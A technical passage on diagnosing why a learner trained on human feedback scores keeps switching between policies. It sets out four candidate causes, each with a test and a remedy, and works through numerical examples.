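Before looking for a cause, a trainer should check that the learner is returning to earlier policies. The trainer needs saved copies of the policy and, for each score, a record of the state, the action, the time and the probability with which the learner chose the action. If the learner is moving in circles under one policy, its choices at each state stay the same. Churn changes many choices but may not bring back an earlier policy or change the task reward. If the saved policies repeat, four tests help to separate the causes.

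| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function approximation | Collect scores under one frozen policy, then train a new learner on them without letting them change | The new learner still switches | Separate the states that share estimates, or widen the gaps between action values |
| Mixed baselines | Freeze the policy, score every action afresh, and rank the actions using only these scores | The fresh ranking is right and the stored one is wrong | Discard old scores, compare scores from the same period, or use COACH |
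| No single-action fixed point | Freeze each habit in turn and score the alternatives | Some alternative beats every habit | Change the feedback, or allow a random policy |
| Unstable fixed point | Start the learner slightly away from the fixed point | The distance grows | Take smaller steps, regularize, or use a look-ahead |

The fixed-score run should come first, since approximation can cause switching under any kind of feedback. It should use the same network, learning rate and random tries as the original run. If the new learner settles, changing feedback was at least part of the cause. If it keeps switching, the trainer can repeat the test on a small part of the task, with a separate table entry for each state and action. The switching should stop there if shared estimates caused it. If it continues, noise or too large a learning rate is more likely.

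The next step is to freeze the policy while collecting feedback. Every action needs a score under that same policy, including actions the learner no longer takes. Ordinary records lack some of these scores, because a learner that always goes to Damascus never collects a score for Aleppo. The trainer should present the actions in random order, so that fatigue affects them all equally, and keep the session short enough that standards don't drift.

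The test needs more scores when the scores are noisier. In the dog study, people's scores for a single step had a standard deviation of about 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. If one trainer's scores vary as much and the mean scores of two actions differ by 0.4, the test needs about 23 scores per action for the difference to be three times its standard error.

Suppose the habit is A and the frozen scores are 0 for A and −0.4 for B, while the learner's stored estimates are 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B. The trainer correctly ranks A above B, but the learner's estimates reverse that order. Clearing the stored estimates after each change of habit should end the switching. If it doesn't, the trainer should freeze the other habits too.

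With the trainer who withdraws praise, whichever action becomes the habit, the other scores higher, so neither clearing the memory nor more training will help. If the feedback itself is the goal, a random policy may be enough. A trainer who wants A every time should change the feedback, for example by scoring both actions against one shared baseline.

A random policy can be a fixed point even if a learner that starts near it moves away, so it needs the last test. The trainer should start the learner a small distance from the fixed point and see how that distance changes. In the retraining example with task rewards of 1.4 and 1, each round overshot the fixed point, leaving the policy on the opposite side and 1.2 times as far away. If the learner moved only halfway to its new policy in each round, the distance would shrink to a tenth of its previous value each time.

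If the policy's distance from the fixed point grows even with very small steps, overshooting isn't the cause. A higher temperature or stronger regularization can hold the policy near the fixed point, as in the Repellor Problem, but the policy then never settles on one action. If the policy keeps circling at about the same distance, as with the three styles of answer, it needs a look-ahead or a reference model that is updated in stages.
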